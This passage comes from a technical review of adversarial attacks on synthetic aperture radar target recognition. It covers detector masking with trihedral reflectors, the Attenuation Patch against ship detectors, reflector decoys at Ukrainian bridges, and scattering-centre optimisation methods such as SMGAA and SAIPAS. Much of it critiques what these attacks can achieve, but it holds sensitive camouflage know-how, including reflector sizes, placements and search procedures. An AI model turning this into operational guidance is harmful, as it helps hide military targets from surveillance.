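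The two echoes must also match in strength. A reflector with four times the RCS of the scattering centre returns an echo with twice the amplitude. Even when the echoes are exactly out of phase, the difference between them is as large as the original echo, so the pixel is as bright as before. A still stronger reflector makes the pixel brighter. The vehicle's own echo can also change abruptly with azimuth, which disrupts the match.

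The cancellation also has to last while the aircraft moves. If a reflector and a scattering centre are 20 cm apart across the line of sight, the phase between them changes by about two thirds of a cycle over the 2.9° of azimuth that go into a single MSTAR-like image. Even if they cancel perfectly in the middle of the pass, they partly reinforce each other at both ends, and the processor adds up the whole pass. Cancellation lasts longer when the two points are closer together, but a reflector 15 cm across can't occupy the same spot as the corner it is meant to cancel.

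Even with all this effort, a passive reflector would cancel only one scattering centre. A vehicle covers some 400 resolution cells, and the detector needs only one of them, so cancellation is physically sound but a poor way to hide a vehicle. It may matter more for misidentification, where dimming a single bright point over a few degrees of viewing angle could be enough to change a network's classification. An optimiser that knows the viewing angle and models phase could exploit this.

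### Masking and its remedy

A bright object in the boundary ring around a vehicle can mask it. El-Darymli and colleagues note that a detector that averages the ring assumes the window contains at most one target. The object breaks this assumption and raises the threshold for the pixel in the middle, which can hide the vehicle there.

A single trihedral in the ring can raise the threshold substantially. Suppose that 55 of the 56 ring pixels have the mean intensity of the ground and the last holds the 15 cm trihedral, at about 240 times that mean. The ring's average rises to 5.2 times the ground mean, and the threshold rises from 15.7 to about 82 times the ground mean. A cell at 30 times the ground mean now goes undetected, but the median vehicle's brightest pixel, at 370 times, is still detected. If the trihedral instead has 30 cm edges and is again seen along its axis, the threshold rises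 to more than 1,000 times the ground mean, which is above the vehicle's brightest pixel.

In theory, one well-placed reflector can hide a vehicle from the simplest kind of detector. But the detector flags the reflector's own pixel, which is thousands of times as bright as the ground. The system then cuts out a chip around the reflector for the classifier. A vehicle a few metres away is still in that chip, though off-centre, which may make it harder to classify.

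Radar engineers have also known about masking for decades, because ordinary targets mask one another when they are close together. In 1983, Rohling introduced the standard remedy, which replaces the average of the ring with an order statistic. The detector sorts the ring pixels by brightness and takes the one at a fixed rank, for example three quarters of the way up, which in a ring of 56 is the 42nd dimmest. If one of the 56 is a reflector, the 42nd value rises by about 4% on average, whether the reflector is a hundred or a million times as bright as the grass.

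Weinberg, of Australia's defence science organisation, compares the two methods in simulation, with 32 reference cells and a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000. An interfering target of up to 30 dB in the reference cells seriously degraded the averaging detector but affected the order-statistic detector less. Averaging detects better when the background is clean. An order-statistic detector that uses the value three quarters of the way up the ranked reference cells fails once bright objects fill more than a quarter of those cells.

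Other remedies remove the bright pixels before estimating the background. *Wilcoxon Nonparametric CFAR Scheme for Ship Detection in SAR Image* (2024) lists several for ships, including one that repeatedly detects and deletes target pixels and one that cuts off the bright end of the distribution. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CT-CFAR*, combine truncation with a record of earlier side lobes. They report accurate detection in simulations and real measurements without knowing beforehand which samples are abnormal, although their work concerns radar in general, not SAR images of vehicles.

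Masking a vehicle from these detectors would require brightening the ground all around it. To raise the ideal threshold to the median vehicle's brightest pixel, the ground would need to return about 27 times its normal signal, equivalent to a radar cross-section of 0.25 m² in every one-foot cell. A square of 20 by 20 m has about 4,300 such cells. Even if brightening slightly more than a quarter of them were enough, it would take over a thousand reflecting objects, and the adversarial papers use only a handful. Clouds of chaff (fine metal-coated fibres), powerful noise jamming or a row of buildings might brighten the background enough.

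### A patch that darkens ships

Many newer detectors are neural networks that learn from examples to identify the patches of an image that contain a target. Such a network has no explicit rule about brightness, so the threshold arithmetic does not apply to it directly. It might miss a bright target whose pattern is unlike those in its training examples.

Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, attack such networks on images of ships. Earlier patch attacks paste a rectangle of new pixels over part of the picture, which looks conspicuous in a radar image. The Attenuation Patch is subtracted from the pixels that are already there:

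x′ = x − δ inside the patch, x′ = x elsewhere

Here x is the image and δ is the patch. Zhang and colleagues optimise the patch with repeated gradient-sign steps that increase the detector's loss. At each step they apply random crops, rotations and changes in brightness, so that the patch does not depend on one version of the image. To keep the darkened ship looking plausible, they also tie the patch's average strength to a set fraction of the average intensity underneath it and clip values more than two standard deviations from that average.

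The test used 100 randomly chosen 256-by-256-pixel images from a public set of ship chips. The main detector was YOLOv5-M, a medium-sized model from a widely used family of object detectors, and the attack on it was white-box. The main score, mAP50, runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many of the ships the detector finds with how many of its detections are right. A detection counts as right if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

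| Attack on YOLOv5-M | mAP50 | Missed ships | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 4.0% | 0.043 |
| DPatch | 90.4 | 6.5% | 0.052 |
| RobustDPatch | 92.2 | 8.7% | 0.143 |
| AdvPatch | 64.0 | 30.4% | 0.668 |
| Attenuation Patch | 37.2 | 41.3% | 1.021 |

The patch also transferred to five other YOLO detectors. (The text of the paper gives the clean mAP50 as 96.7 instead of 97.9, which hardly matters beside a drop of 60 points.)

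The comparison between attacks is less fair than it appears in the table. Zhang and colleagues used the true labels to choose the position and size of their own patch, so it always lay on a ship, but they placed the rival patches at random. Some of their patch's advantage must come from knowing where the ships were, and the experiment can't separate that from the benefit of subtraction.

The detector still found almost 59% of the ships, so the patch did not reliably hide them either. False alarms rose from about 4 per 100 images to about 102. This makes the detector much less useful, but anyone reading its output would probably notice that something is wrong.

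Zhang and colleagues propose that a jammer could transmit a signal that combines with the ship's echo at the receiver, so that the radar's own processor produces the darkened image. No experiment has tested this yet. Their experiments altered finished images and generated no jamming signal. A suitable signal exists in principle because the processing is linear up to the complex image, but an added signal darkens a pixel only if it opposes the echo already there. The jammer would have to solve the cancellation problem described on the previous pages for every darkened cell at once, while tracking the radar's waveform and position to a fraction of a wavelength.

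The same requirement rules out a passive version, because a fixed metal reflector returns a phase set by its distance from the radar and cannot adjust it from cell to cell. The Attenuation Patch therefore supports the claim that neural detectors are fragile, but gives little reason to think reflectors could hide a ship or a tank from them.

### Reflectors and decoys in Ukraine

Armies use corner reflectors against radar, and the best-documented recent cases come from the war in Ukraine. In those cases, the reflectors appear to have acted as decoys for bridges or masked them.

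Around 29 June 2022, Russia towed two barges covered in radar reflectors to the Kerch Bridge, which connects Russia with occupied Crimea, according to Covert Shores' *Russia Deploys Unusual Decoys To Protect Strategic Bridge To Crimea*. The Black Sea Fleet otherwise uses such barges as targets. Covert Shores, a site that analyses naval forces from public sources, thought the two barges were decoys meant to confuse Ukrainian missiles.

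A more elaborate case followed near Kherson in southern Ukraine. In July, Ukrainian rockets damaged the Antonivskiy road bridge over the Dnipro and a railway bridge a few miles away. SAR data then showed what looked like a pontoon bridge under construction beside the railway bridge. The War Zone's *Russia Is Building ‘Ghost Bridges’ With Radar Reflectors In Ukraine* reports that satellite photographs showed no such bridge, and that sharper photographs showed lines of pyramid-shaped reflectors in the water next to both damaged bridges.

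Observers disagreed about the purpose of the reflectors. Britain's Ministry of Defence judged on 4 August that they were "likely being used to hide the bridge" from SAR imagery and possibly from missile targeting equipment, which would be masking, according to a statement carried by Business Recorder. The War Zone described a phantom bridge beside the real one, which would be a decoy. The reported radar data fit the decoy interpretation better, since the reflectors produced an extra bridge and the reports do not mention the real ones disappearing.

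The reflectors are unlikely to have protected anything. The rockets that had hit the bridges steer by satellite and inertial navigation, so a false radar echo would not divert them. The War Zone noted that Ukraine's only radar-guided missiles at the time were Harpoon and Neptune, both designed mainly to sink ships. Its possible explanations for the reflectors included fear of an improvised attack with those missiles, an attempt to hinder surveillance, and a wish to be seen doing something. By 10 September the barges at Kerch were gone, and Covert Shores' *Russia Removes 2 Radar Decoys Protecting Kerch Bridge* concluded that the effort had been in vain.

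The Kherson case shows that simple reflectors can put a convincing false structure into real satellite radar images, at least for a few days. A second sensor exposed the false bridge. None of these reports describes a missile targeting the reflectors or a commander changing a plan because of them. They also don't mention recognition software, so they don't show how a neural network would have labelled the bridge.

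Newer decoys also imitate radio emissions. TechRadar's *Make them see what isn't there* describes Mockingbird, a Ukrainian transmitter that reproduces the signals of radars, drones and command posts. Its maker, Clarum Electronic Systems, argues that physical decoys now fool experienced drone operators less often because they don't transmit as real equipment does. Clarum says it has tested Mockingbird in combat, where it reproduced one type of radar and several kinds of drone signal, but has published no independent measurements of its effect. Mockingbird targets receivers that listen for transmissions. An imaging radar supplies its own signal, so a vehicle shows up in its images even when it isn't transmitting.

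## Choosing where reflectors go when the viewing angle is known

Whether a reflector changes a classifier's answer depends on where it stands and how strong its echo is. Researchers choose both in simulation, using a program that searches for the arrangement most likely to cause an error. In the simplest case, the attacker knows exactly where the radar will be, so the arrangement only has to work in one image.

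### The scattering centre model

Many of these attacks describe a reflector with the attributed scattering centre model, which Gerry, Potter and two colleagues published in 1999. The model describes each scattering centre with seven numbers. Peng and colleagues built their Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack (SMGAA) on it in 2022, and most later papers start from SMGAA. The table gives the ranges that SMGAA searches.

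| Parameter | Meaning | Range in SMGAA |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strength of the echo | 0 to 10, with a separate cap on brightness |
| x | Position in range | 0 to 87 pixels |
| y | Position along the flight path | 0 to 87 pixels |
| α | Change of the echo with frequency | −1 to 1, in steps of 0.5 |
| L | Length, for plates and edges | 0 to 5 pixels (about 1 m) |
| φ̄ | Direction that a long scatterer faces | within 1.5° of the middle of the pass |
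| γ | Change of a small scatterer's echo with direction | 0 to 2, after rescaling |

The model combines them into one formula for the echo:

E(f, φ) = A × (jf/f_c)^α × exp[−j(4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)] × sinc[(2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ̄)] × exp(−2πfγ sin φ)

Here f is a frequency within the chirp, f_c is the centre frequency, and φ is the radar's direction at one moment of the pass, measured from the middle. c is the speed of light, j is the square root of −1, and sinc(u) means sin(u)/u. E is a complex number that gives the strength and phase of the echo. For several scatterers, the program adds their values of E.

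The factor with α describes how amplitude varies with frequency. For a trihedral, α is 1, so the amplitude rises in proportion to frequency, consistent with its peak RCS rising as frequency squared. α is 0 for a sphere and −1 for diffraction at a sharp corner. The MSTAR radar's band extends only 3% to either side of its centre, so even a trihedral's amplitude changes by no more than 3% between the centre and edge of the band.

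The next factor is the round-trip phase, which depends on the reflector's position (x, y). A larger x delays the phase. As the radar moves along its path, sin φ changes, which shifts the phase at a rate that depends on y.

The sinc factor describes long scatterers, such as the side of a box, which return a strong echo only when the radar faces them squarely. At 9.6 GHz, the echo of a plate one metre long falls to zero when the radar is 0.9° off the perpendicular. For a small reflector, L is 0 and the factor equals 1.

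The last factor lets a small scatterer's echo grow or fade during the pass. Within SMGAA's limits, it changes the amplitude by about 5% at most.

In images like these, α and γ hardly matter. Peng and colleagues confirmed this by changing both after the search, and the fooling rate stayed the same. A small reflector can therefore be treated as a bright dot with only a position and a strength.

To turn the computed echoes into an image, the program evaluates the formula at 85 frequencies in each of 85 directions. The samples form a fan, with one ray per direction, so the program resamples them onto a rectangular grid with axes f cos φ and f sin φ. On this grid, a scatterer's phase changes at a steady rate along each axis, and the two rates are proportional to its coordinates x and y. The program then applies the usual weighting to reduce side lobes, pads the samples with zeros to 128 by 128,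 and takes an inverse Fourier transform. The transform separates the signal by these rates, which concentrates each scatterer's echo in a spot at (x, y). The magnitude of the result is an image of the reflectors alone on a black background.

### The optimisation problem

Let X be the recorded image of the vehicle, t its true class and F the classifier. Let θᵢ stand for the seven parameters of scatterer i, and let I be the picture computed from all N scatterers. The attacker tries to solve

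maximise ℒ(F(X + I(θ₁, …, θ_N)), t) over θ₁, …, θ_N

subject to θ_min ≤ θᵢ ≤ θ_max for every i

The loss ℒ is usually the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. SMGAA stops early once p falls below 0.1. The probabilities of the ten classes add up to 1, so some other class must then have a higher probability.

Both X and I are magnitude images. Peng and colleagues justify adding them by citing the linearity of the Fourier transform, which applies to the complex images. Adding magnitudes treats every reflector as in phase with the vehicle's echo, so a simulated reflector can brighten a pixel but never dim it. SMGAA therefore cannot find arrangements that work by cancelling one of the vehicle's scattering centres.

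A program can solve this problem with gradients, as pixel attacks do, adjusting all the parameters together, because the formula and the network are both differentiable. The positions are difficult to optimize this way because the loss has many separate peaks across the image, and the gradient only shows which way is uphill from the current position. A dot on the wrong side of the vehicle may have to cross a stretch where it has no effect before it reaches a spot where it fools the network.

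SMGAA gets around this mainly by starting from 100 random arrangements, each of which it adjusts up to 90 times. Every step follows the sign of the gradient, but its size is partly random. If a step fails to raise the loss, the program still accepts it half the time, which lets an arrangement move off a minor peak. The program adjusts each arrangement independently and keeps the best one.

Evolutionary search also starts from a random population but doesn't use gradients. In a genetic algorithm, the program scores every arrangement, then combines and randomly alters the better ones to make the next generation. Because it needs only the loss for each candidate, the simulation can contain abrupt changes, such as a reflector's echo disappearing when the radar leaves the sector that reflector covers.

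Lemeire and colleagues compared four methods that need no gradients, on a harder problem in which one arrangement has to work from many directions. Each method got the same number of trials, about 2,400. A genetic algorithm reached an average fooling rate of 63.6%. Differential evolution, which creates candidates from the differences between existing ones, reached 48.6%, and particle swarm optimisation, in which candidates move toward the best positions found so far, reached 48.1%. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores and uses it to choose the next trial, reached only 35.0%, possibly because the model fitted the loss poorly. The comparison included no gradient method, so it does not show whether evolutionary search is better than SMGAA's approach.

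These gaps are large enough that a low fooling rate elsewhere in the literature may be due to a weak search rather than a robust network.

### What one, two and three scatterers achieved

According to Peng and colleagues, Dang and others first used a scattering model to design a perturbation in 2021, before SMGAA, and fooled a simple two-class classifier 42% of the time. SMGAA was tested on eight neural networks and ten classes, with 100 test images per class. The table gives the fooling rates in per cent.

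| Network | One scatterer | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 67.3 | 87.4 | 93.0 |
| VGG11 | 49.5 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| ResNet50 | 50.2 | 73.2 | 85.3 |
| DenseNet121 | 43.8 | 69.0 | 81.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 39.5 | 62.8 | 74.8 |
| AConvNet | 60.4 | 82.4 | 91.9 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 59.2 | 79.4 | 88.8 |
| SqueezeNet | 59.6 | 83.9 | 92.3 |
| **Average** | **53.7** | **77.1** | **87.2** |

The program ran a separate search for every image and every network, so the 87.2% is the share of cases in which it found some arrangement of three scatterers that worked, not the share of images fooled by a single arrangement. The attacks were white-box, and three scatterers designed on one network fooled the other seven only 25.7% of the time on average.

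Limiting the attack to a few scatterers does not weaken it much. Peng and colleagues compared SMGAA with a pixel attack that could change about as many pixels as the scatterers covered and set each one freely. The pixel attack did better than one scatterer, with a success rate of 65.6%, but worse than three, at 80.4%. When a median filter then smoothed the images, the pixel attack's rate fell to 0.2%, while the three scatterers still reached 62.7%. A median filter removes isolated odd pixels, but a scatterer spreads over several neighbouring pixels, as a real echo does.

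The networks mistook each type of vehicle mostly for two to five others, and these were similar from one network to the next. In one example, AConvNet classified a rocket launcher as a tank with 97.4% confidence.

In a smaller test with 100 images and one scatterer, long scatterers such as edges and two-plate corners averaged 57.5%, far more than small ones. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of pixels that a long scatterer changes. However, long scatterers are harder to use in a physical object because they need the most precise aim. A trihedral can be aimed much less precisely, but it belongs to the weaker group.

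The scatterer's brightness also affected the results. SMGAA normally keeps a scatterer no brighter than the vehicle's brightest pixel, which gave an average rate of 45.6% in the smaller test. Letting the scatterer exceed that limit by 0.5 dB raised the rate to 69.0%, and 1.5 dB raised it to 79.3%. This is partly because recognition software usually scales each image to its brightest pixel, so a very bright point darkens everything else, including the vehicle. A 30 cm triangular trihedral seen along its axis is about 10 dB stronger than the brightest pixel of the median large vehicle. Real reflectors could therefore disturb a classifier more than SMGAA's capped scatterers do, at least if the software scales images this way.

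### The shadow objection

SMGAA starts its scatterers at random places on the vehicle or in its radar shadow. Peng and colleagues chose these areas because they carry most of the information about the vehicle's structure. Starting there gave the average of 45.6% in the smaller test, compared with 34.0% for starts anywhere in the image and 20.9% for starts in the background. They also mapped where the successful scatterers ended up and found that the most vulnerable places were mainly the shadowed areas and the sides of the vehicle.

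A reflector on the ground in the shadow receives almost no radar energy, so it returns almost none. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) raise this as their main objection to SMGAA in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*. SMGAA's formula has no term for whether the beam reaches a scatterer, so the program can put a bright dot in the middle of the shadow. The dot strongly affects the network's output because training images rarely contain one there. Lemeire and colleagues agree that SMGAA therefore doesn't guarantee an attack that anyone could carry out.

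The objection holds for objects on the ground, but not always for raised ones. If a vehicle is 2.5 m high and the beam points 15° below the horizontal, the beam passes about 1.2 m above the ground five metres behind the edge that casts the shadow. An object higher than that is lit, but it shifts toward the radar in the image by only a few tens of centimetres, so it still appears inside the dark area. SMGAA's parameters don't include height, so they don't distinguish an impossible object on the ground from a possible one on a support.

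Ye and colleagues solve the problem by keeping every scatterer on the vehicle. In their On-Target Scatterer Attack, the program adds a positioning score to the loss. A segmentation algorithm first marks the pixels that belong to the vehicle. For a scatterer at (x, y), the score adds up a contribution from every such pixel (x′, y′) and cuts off the total at a maximum:

S(x, y) = min( Σ exp(−[(x − x′)² + (y − y′)²] / 2σ²), S_max )

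The program then maximises

ℒ(F(X + I), t) + (λ/N) Σ S(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where λ sets the weight of the score. Ye and colleagues use σ = 0.4 pixels, S_max = 0.5 and λ = 10.

The cut-off makes the score flat across the vehicle, so the loss alone determines where a scatterer moves within it. A scatterer exactly on a vehicle pixel gets a contribution of 1 from that pixel alone, which is already above the maximum, and even midway between four vehicle pixels the sum is about 0.84. About half a pixel beyond the outermost pixels, the sum drops below 0.5 and its slope pushes the scatterer back. This push weakens quickly with distance, as the score is only about 0.05 one pixel outside a straight edge and practically zero at two pixels. The method still works because every scatterer starts on the vehicle and only needs to be stopped at the edge.

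Ye and colleagues tested the attack on eight convolutional networks and one graph neural network, which treats the image as a set of linked points. They used 100 MSTAR images, ten per class, that all nine networks had classified correctly. Before scoring this attack and SMGAA, they deleted every scatterer that was not on the vehicle. Under this rule, the On-Target Scatterer Attack had significantly higher success rates with one, two and three scatterers.

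The rule almost guarantees that result. SMGAA was not constrained to the vehicle, and the rule removed each scatterer it placed in the shadow before the test. If all of them were removed, the network received the original image and classified it correctly. The comparison confirms that SMGAA relies heavily on places off the vehicle, but a version confined to the vehicle would have made a fairer comparison. The rule is also stricter than the physics, because the radar lights the ground in front of and beside the vehicle, and a reflector there would show up well.

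Placing scatterers on the vehicle has other advantages. The vehicle's surface stays in place when the radar approaches from another side, whereas its shadow moves. Scatterers attached to the vehicle also travel with it. Ye and colleagues present both advantages as steps toward future attacks, since their own experiments cover stationary vehicles seen from fixed directions.

### From a set of numbers to an object

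Even if every scatterer is in a lit place, the parameters of SMGAA and the On-Target Scatterer Attack describe only an echo, and many objects can produce the same one. Suppose the program's output specifies a dot as bright as the median large vehicle's brightest pixel, an RCS of 3.5 m². A triangular trihedral with 17 cm edges would produce it if its axis pointed at the radar, and so would a metal sphere 2.1 m across. Someone could clearly build the trihedral, so a small scatterer is usually realistic. For a long scatterer, the builder would need a plate or a two-plate corner with the specified length and echo strength, and would have to aim it to within a fraction of a degree.

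Ruan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述*, a survey of adversarial attacks on SAR target recognition, call attacks of this kind "pseudo-physical". They object that the attacks apply scattering theory to a finished image, ignore how the radar forms that image, and do not extend to three-dimensional objects. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) uses nearly the same label, but acknowledges that a clear basis in scattering makes such perturbations more likely to be physically usable. The label seems fair. SMGAA shows that a few plausible echoes are enough to mislead a network, but it does not design the objects that would produce them.

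*Physics-Oriented Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Target Recognition* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tries to account for how a deployed device changes the radar imaging equations. The method first sets the position and size of each scatterer using SAR-BagNet, a tool that shows which regions of the image a classifier relies on. It then refines the scatterer's electromagnetic, structural and texture parameters. The classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 14.4%, but the vehicle images were themselves simulated. Structure and texture are closer to a building plan than amplitude is, though they describe something buildable only if the method is limited to properties that real materials have.

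*A Physically Realizable Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Target Recognition Model* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one behind the Attenuation Patch, also treats position and material as separate problems. One part of the method uses a map of the network's attention to find small regions on the vehicle to alter. The other computes realistic images of scatterers and searches for the best place to put them in the background. Together, the two parts fooled five networks about 90% of the time.

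In the attack by Lemeire and colleagues, the background scatterers represent corner reflectors. The method simulates their echoes and runs them through a radar processor to get the pixels. This is more realistic than SMGAA's procedure, although it uses a simple scattering model that assumes strong echoes. The alterations on the vehicle represent "SAR stickers", whose physical properties Lemeire and colleagues call uncertain. The reflectors could therefore be built, but the stickers still lack a material. The 90% figure is for both parts combined, so treating it as a result for reflectors alone would overstate what is known.

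The most concrete object comes from *SAR-PAA* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), which places corner reflectors around the vehicle but not on it, using a search meant to raise the classifier's loss. The reflectors measure 40 by 40 by 20 cm, according to Lemeire and colleagues, who chose 30 cm trihedrals for their own simulations partly because the size was comparable. A metalworker could make such a reflector from the dimensions alone, and it is large enough to show up clearly beside a vehicle when it faces the radar.

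*幅值调制引导的SAR图像对抗样本生成方法* (*Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery*) is newer but returns to bare scattering centres instead of buildable objects. Differential evolution chooses only their positions and amplitudes, and a mask keeps them on the vehicle, which avoids the shadow objection. The method also limits the amplitudes to a radar system's dynamic range, the span between the weakest and strongest echoes it can record, and checks the result by simulating the echoes. It averaged 35.8% on ten networks, including both transformers and convolutional networks. SMGAA's figure was much higher, at 87.2%, but it was tested on different networks and the newer method deliberately keeps its changes inconspicuous, so the gap is weak evidence of which search is better. The method does not design reflectors, though a builder could match each amplitude with a trihedral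 of the right size.

Su, Quan and Cai (2025), in *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR*, change only the pixels of the image, using parameters that don't correspond to any object on the ground. Their program searches for compromises between misleading the classifier and keeping the image similar to the original. At the compromise they recommend, accuracy drops to 28.8%.

All the reflector attacks in this section assume that the attacker knows the viewing angle. Lemeire and colleagues add that earlier attacks also assume the attacker can point every reflector exactly at the radar. This is conceivable for a single satellite on a known orbit, because its passes are predictable. But Lemeire and colleagues count 55 radar satellites operated by two companies, Capella Space and ICEYE, as of June 2025, and an aircraft can approach from any direction. A crew that prepared for one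 pass would have to rearrange its reflectors before the next, and a second radar observing from another side at the same time would record an arrangement not optimised for its viewing angle.

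## When the viewing angle is unknown

Reflectors arranged to fool a network in a single radar image may work only because of details specific to that image. If the viewing angle shifts by a few degrees, those details change and the network may recognise the vehicle again. An attacker who can't predict the radar's direction needs one arrangement that works from many directions.

### Why a few degrees matter

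A reflector fixed to a vehicle stays in the same place on the hull as the radar moves around, but the vehicle's own bright points change in strength. The network then receives the same added dot in a different pattern, so the combination that led to the wrong class is no longer present.

The dot also moves within the image, because the image's axes follow the radar's line of sight. For every 5° change in azimuth, a reflector three metres from the vehicle's centre shifts by 26 cm, about one resolution cell. Peng and colleagues tested how much displacement SMGAA tolerates by moving the finished scatterers and running AConvNet again. The fooling rate fell faster for shifts in range than for shifts along the flight path. Making the scatterers much brighter or dimmer also lowered it. A real change of viewing angle would probably lower it more, because it would also change the vehicle's own image,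 which stayed the same in this test.

SMGAA's search adds to the problem because it stops once the network clearly misclassifies the one image being attacked. Its objective doesn't favour positions that would still work if the image changed slightly.

### Averaging the loss over directions

Attacks on cameras faced this difficulty earlier. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) cites experiments in which altered pictures stopped fooling classifiers once the viewpoint changed, and introduces a remedy called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a range of changes that the picture is likely to undergo, such as rotations. At each step, the program applies a random sample of these changes to the altered picture and adjusts the picture to improve the average result, which is poor if the alteration works under only one rotation.

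A program can't rotate a radar image to produce the view from 30° farther around, because the image contains no echoes from surfaces the radar did not illuminate. The attacker therefore needs a recording or simulation for each direction. Lemeire and colleagues chose MSTAR because the other public datasets they considered lack repeated images of the same scene from many angles.

Let X₁ to X_N be recorded images of one vehicle from N directions, and let Iₙ(Θ) be the simulated image of the reflectors from direction n. The attacker solves

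maximise (1/N) Σₙ ℒ(F(Xₙ + Iₙ(Θ)), t) over Θ

where F is the classifier, t is the true class and ℒ is the cross-entropy loss, as before. Θ describes the reflectors' positions and orientations, and it is the same in every term of the sum.

A high average loss doesn't guarantee a high fooling rate. Suppose one arrangement cuts the probability of the true class to 0.01% in one of four views and leaves it at 90% in the other three. Its average loss is 2.4, but it fools the network only once. A second arrangement leaves the true class at 20% in all four views, with most of the rest on a single wrong class. It fools the network every time, but its average loss is 1.6, so the search would select the first.

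Lemeire and colleagues use the loss because the fooling rate changes in jumps. Their genetic algorithm needs no gradient, so it could have maximised the fooling rate directly, but using the loss lets it rank arrangements that fool the network equally often.

### What the SAIPAS attacker knows

The Simulated Aspect-angle-Invariant Physical Adversarial SAR attack (SAIPAS) first appeared in November 2025 as SAAIPAA. The October 2026 revision changed most of the results, and the figures below come from that revision unless the text names the first version.

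The attacker knows everything about the network and knows the radar's technical specifications, but not the direction from which the radar will view the vehicle. The attacker can put trihedral reflectors on the vehicle and on the ground, and has time to work out where to place each one and how to aim it. The attack succeeds if the network assigns the vehicle to any wrong class.

The formal definition requires the attack to work from every azimuth and every incidence angle between straight down and horizontal, but the recordings cover far less. For seven of the ten vehicles, MSTAR has images only at depression angles of 15° and 17°, so the experiment tests them at an unknown azimuth and a low, nearly constant depression angle.

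### The trihedral's echo

For each view, the program calculates two angles that give the radar's direction relative to the trihedral's plates. The angle θ′ is between the line of sight and the edge where the two upright plates meet, and the azimuth φ′ is measured from one of the other two edges. If either angle is outside 0–90°, the program sets the echo to zero. Otherwise it adds up the contributions of the fifteen paths through the trihedral.

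On a path with several bounces, the program treats every bounce except the last as a mirror reflection. This shows which part of the last plate the wave reaches. The program then calculates the electric currents that the wave drives in that part, and adds up the field that they send back toward the radar. Apart from a constant factor and the sign, typical contributions are:

One bounce, off the floor plate: cos θ′ × ∬ exp[j(4π/λ)(x cos φ′ + y sin φ′) sin θ′] dx dy

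Two bounces, off both upright plates: sin θ′ sin φ′ × ∬ exp[j(4π/λ) z cos θ′] dx dz

Three bounces, ending on the floor plate: cos θ′ × ∬ dx dy

The exponential gives the phase of the echo from each point on the plate. After one bounce, the phase varies in both directions across the plate, so the contributions mostly cancel unless the radar faces the plate squarely. After two bounces off the upright plates, the phase varies only with height z, so the echo is strong only when the line of sight is almost perpendicular to the edge that the two plates share. With a 30 cm plate at 9.6 GHz, the echo first falls to zero about 3° from perpendicular.

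After three bounces, every path has the same length, so the exponential drops out of the integral. All parts of the plate contribute in phase, and the integral equals the lit area. Along the axis of a trihedral with square plates, the lit areas for the six three-bounce paths add up to √3a², where a is the edge length. The standard formula for the peak RCS uses this total as the useful area.

These integrals take time to calculate numerically, but they depend only on the trihedral's size and shape and on the two angles. The program can therefore compute them once, store them in a table, and look them up during the search.

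### From echo to search

The program uses the strength of each echo and the changing distance between aircraft and reflector to compute what the radar would record. It keeps only the horizontally polarised part, as the MSTAR radar did, and focuses the samples with the range-Doppler algorithm, a standard SAR processing method. It then adds the image of the reflectors to the recorded image of the vehicle.

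The two images have to line up, but an MSTAR vehicle is only roughly centred in its chip, and the offset varies from image to image. If positions were measured from the centre of the chip, a reflector meant to stay in one spot would shift relative to the hull. Lemeire and colleagues therefore draw a box around the vehicle in every image and measure the reflectors' positions from it. They can't use the brightest rectangle as the box, because only the side facing the radar returns a strong echo.

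Each reflector has two coordinates on the ground and a tilt. For m reflectors, the azimuths follow the rule

φᵢ = φ₁ + (i − 1) × 360°/m

so the search chooses only the first, and the rest follow at equal steps. With four reflectors, this leaves 13 numbers to choose. Together the four cover the full circle, and the radar sees one at a time except near the boundaries between their sectors. As the aircraft circles the vehicle, one bright point grows, fades and disappears, and another appears elsewhere.

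The genetic algorithm scores each candidate list of these 13 numbers by its average loss over the training views. If the views are 10° apart at one depression angle, there are 36 of them, so a search of 2,400 trials needs more than 86,000 simulated images per vehicle. The search produces one arrangement per vehicle, whereas SMGAA produces one per image.

### Four reflectors and the random control

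The table gives the average fooling rates against AConvNet in both versions.

| Test | First version (2025) | Revision (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Four reflectors, optimised | 65.8% | 69.1% |
| Four reflectors, random | 10.3% | 7.4% |
| Three reflectors, optimised | 51.6% | 40.7% |
| Eight reflectors, optimised | 88.3% | 82.2% |
| Four reflectors, training views 90° apart | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| One reflector, angle known exactly | 99.2% | 99.2% |
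| One reflector, angle known to within 45° | 47.3% | 47.3% |

The random control matters most in this table because it tests whether bright dots absent from the training images can confuse a network wherever they appear, without optimisation. In the control, the four reflectors still face four directions 90° apart, but Lemeire and colleagues draw the remaining parameters at random. The fooling rate drops from 69.1% to 7.4%, so adding bright points in all directions is not enough.

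Part of this gap probably arises because some of the control's reflectors are badly aimed. Their tilt is one of the random parameters, and a trihedral that points too steeply upward returns nothing to a low-flying radar. If the control draws tilts evenly from the whole permitted range, about 44% of the reflectors are invisible in the model at a depression angle of 15°. But even if all the errors occurred in views with a visible reflector, the fooling rate in those views would be only about 13%. This correction doesn't account for the fact that some of the visible reflectors would be dim.

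In the first version, Lemeire and colleagues tested the effect of position alone. They fixed every angle, with each trihedral standing as if one plate lay flat on the ground, and searched only for positions. This gave 56.8%, compared with 65.8% when the search also chose the angles, so position appears to account for most of the effect.

However, the control draws positions from the whole scene, much of which is grass. An arrangement that kept its reflectors close to the vehicle might do better than 7.4% without any knowledge of the network. In SMGAA's experiments, scatterers that started on the vehicle or in its shadow fooled the networks more than twice as often as those that started in the background. Random positions on and beside the vehicle, with sensible tilts, would be a harder control to beat. The published control rules out brightness alone as the explanation, but it doesn't show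 how much of the gain requires a search against the network.

### Number and spacing of reflectors

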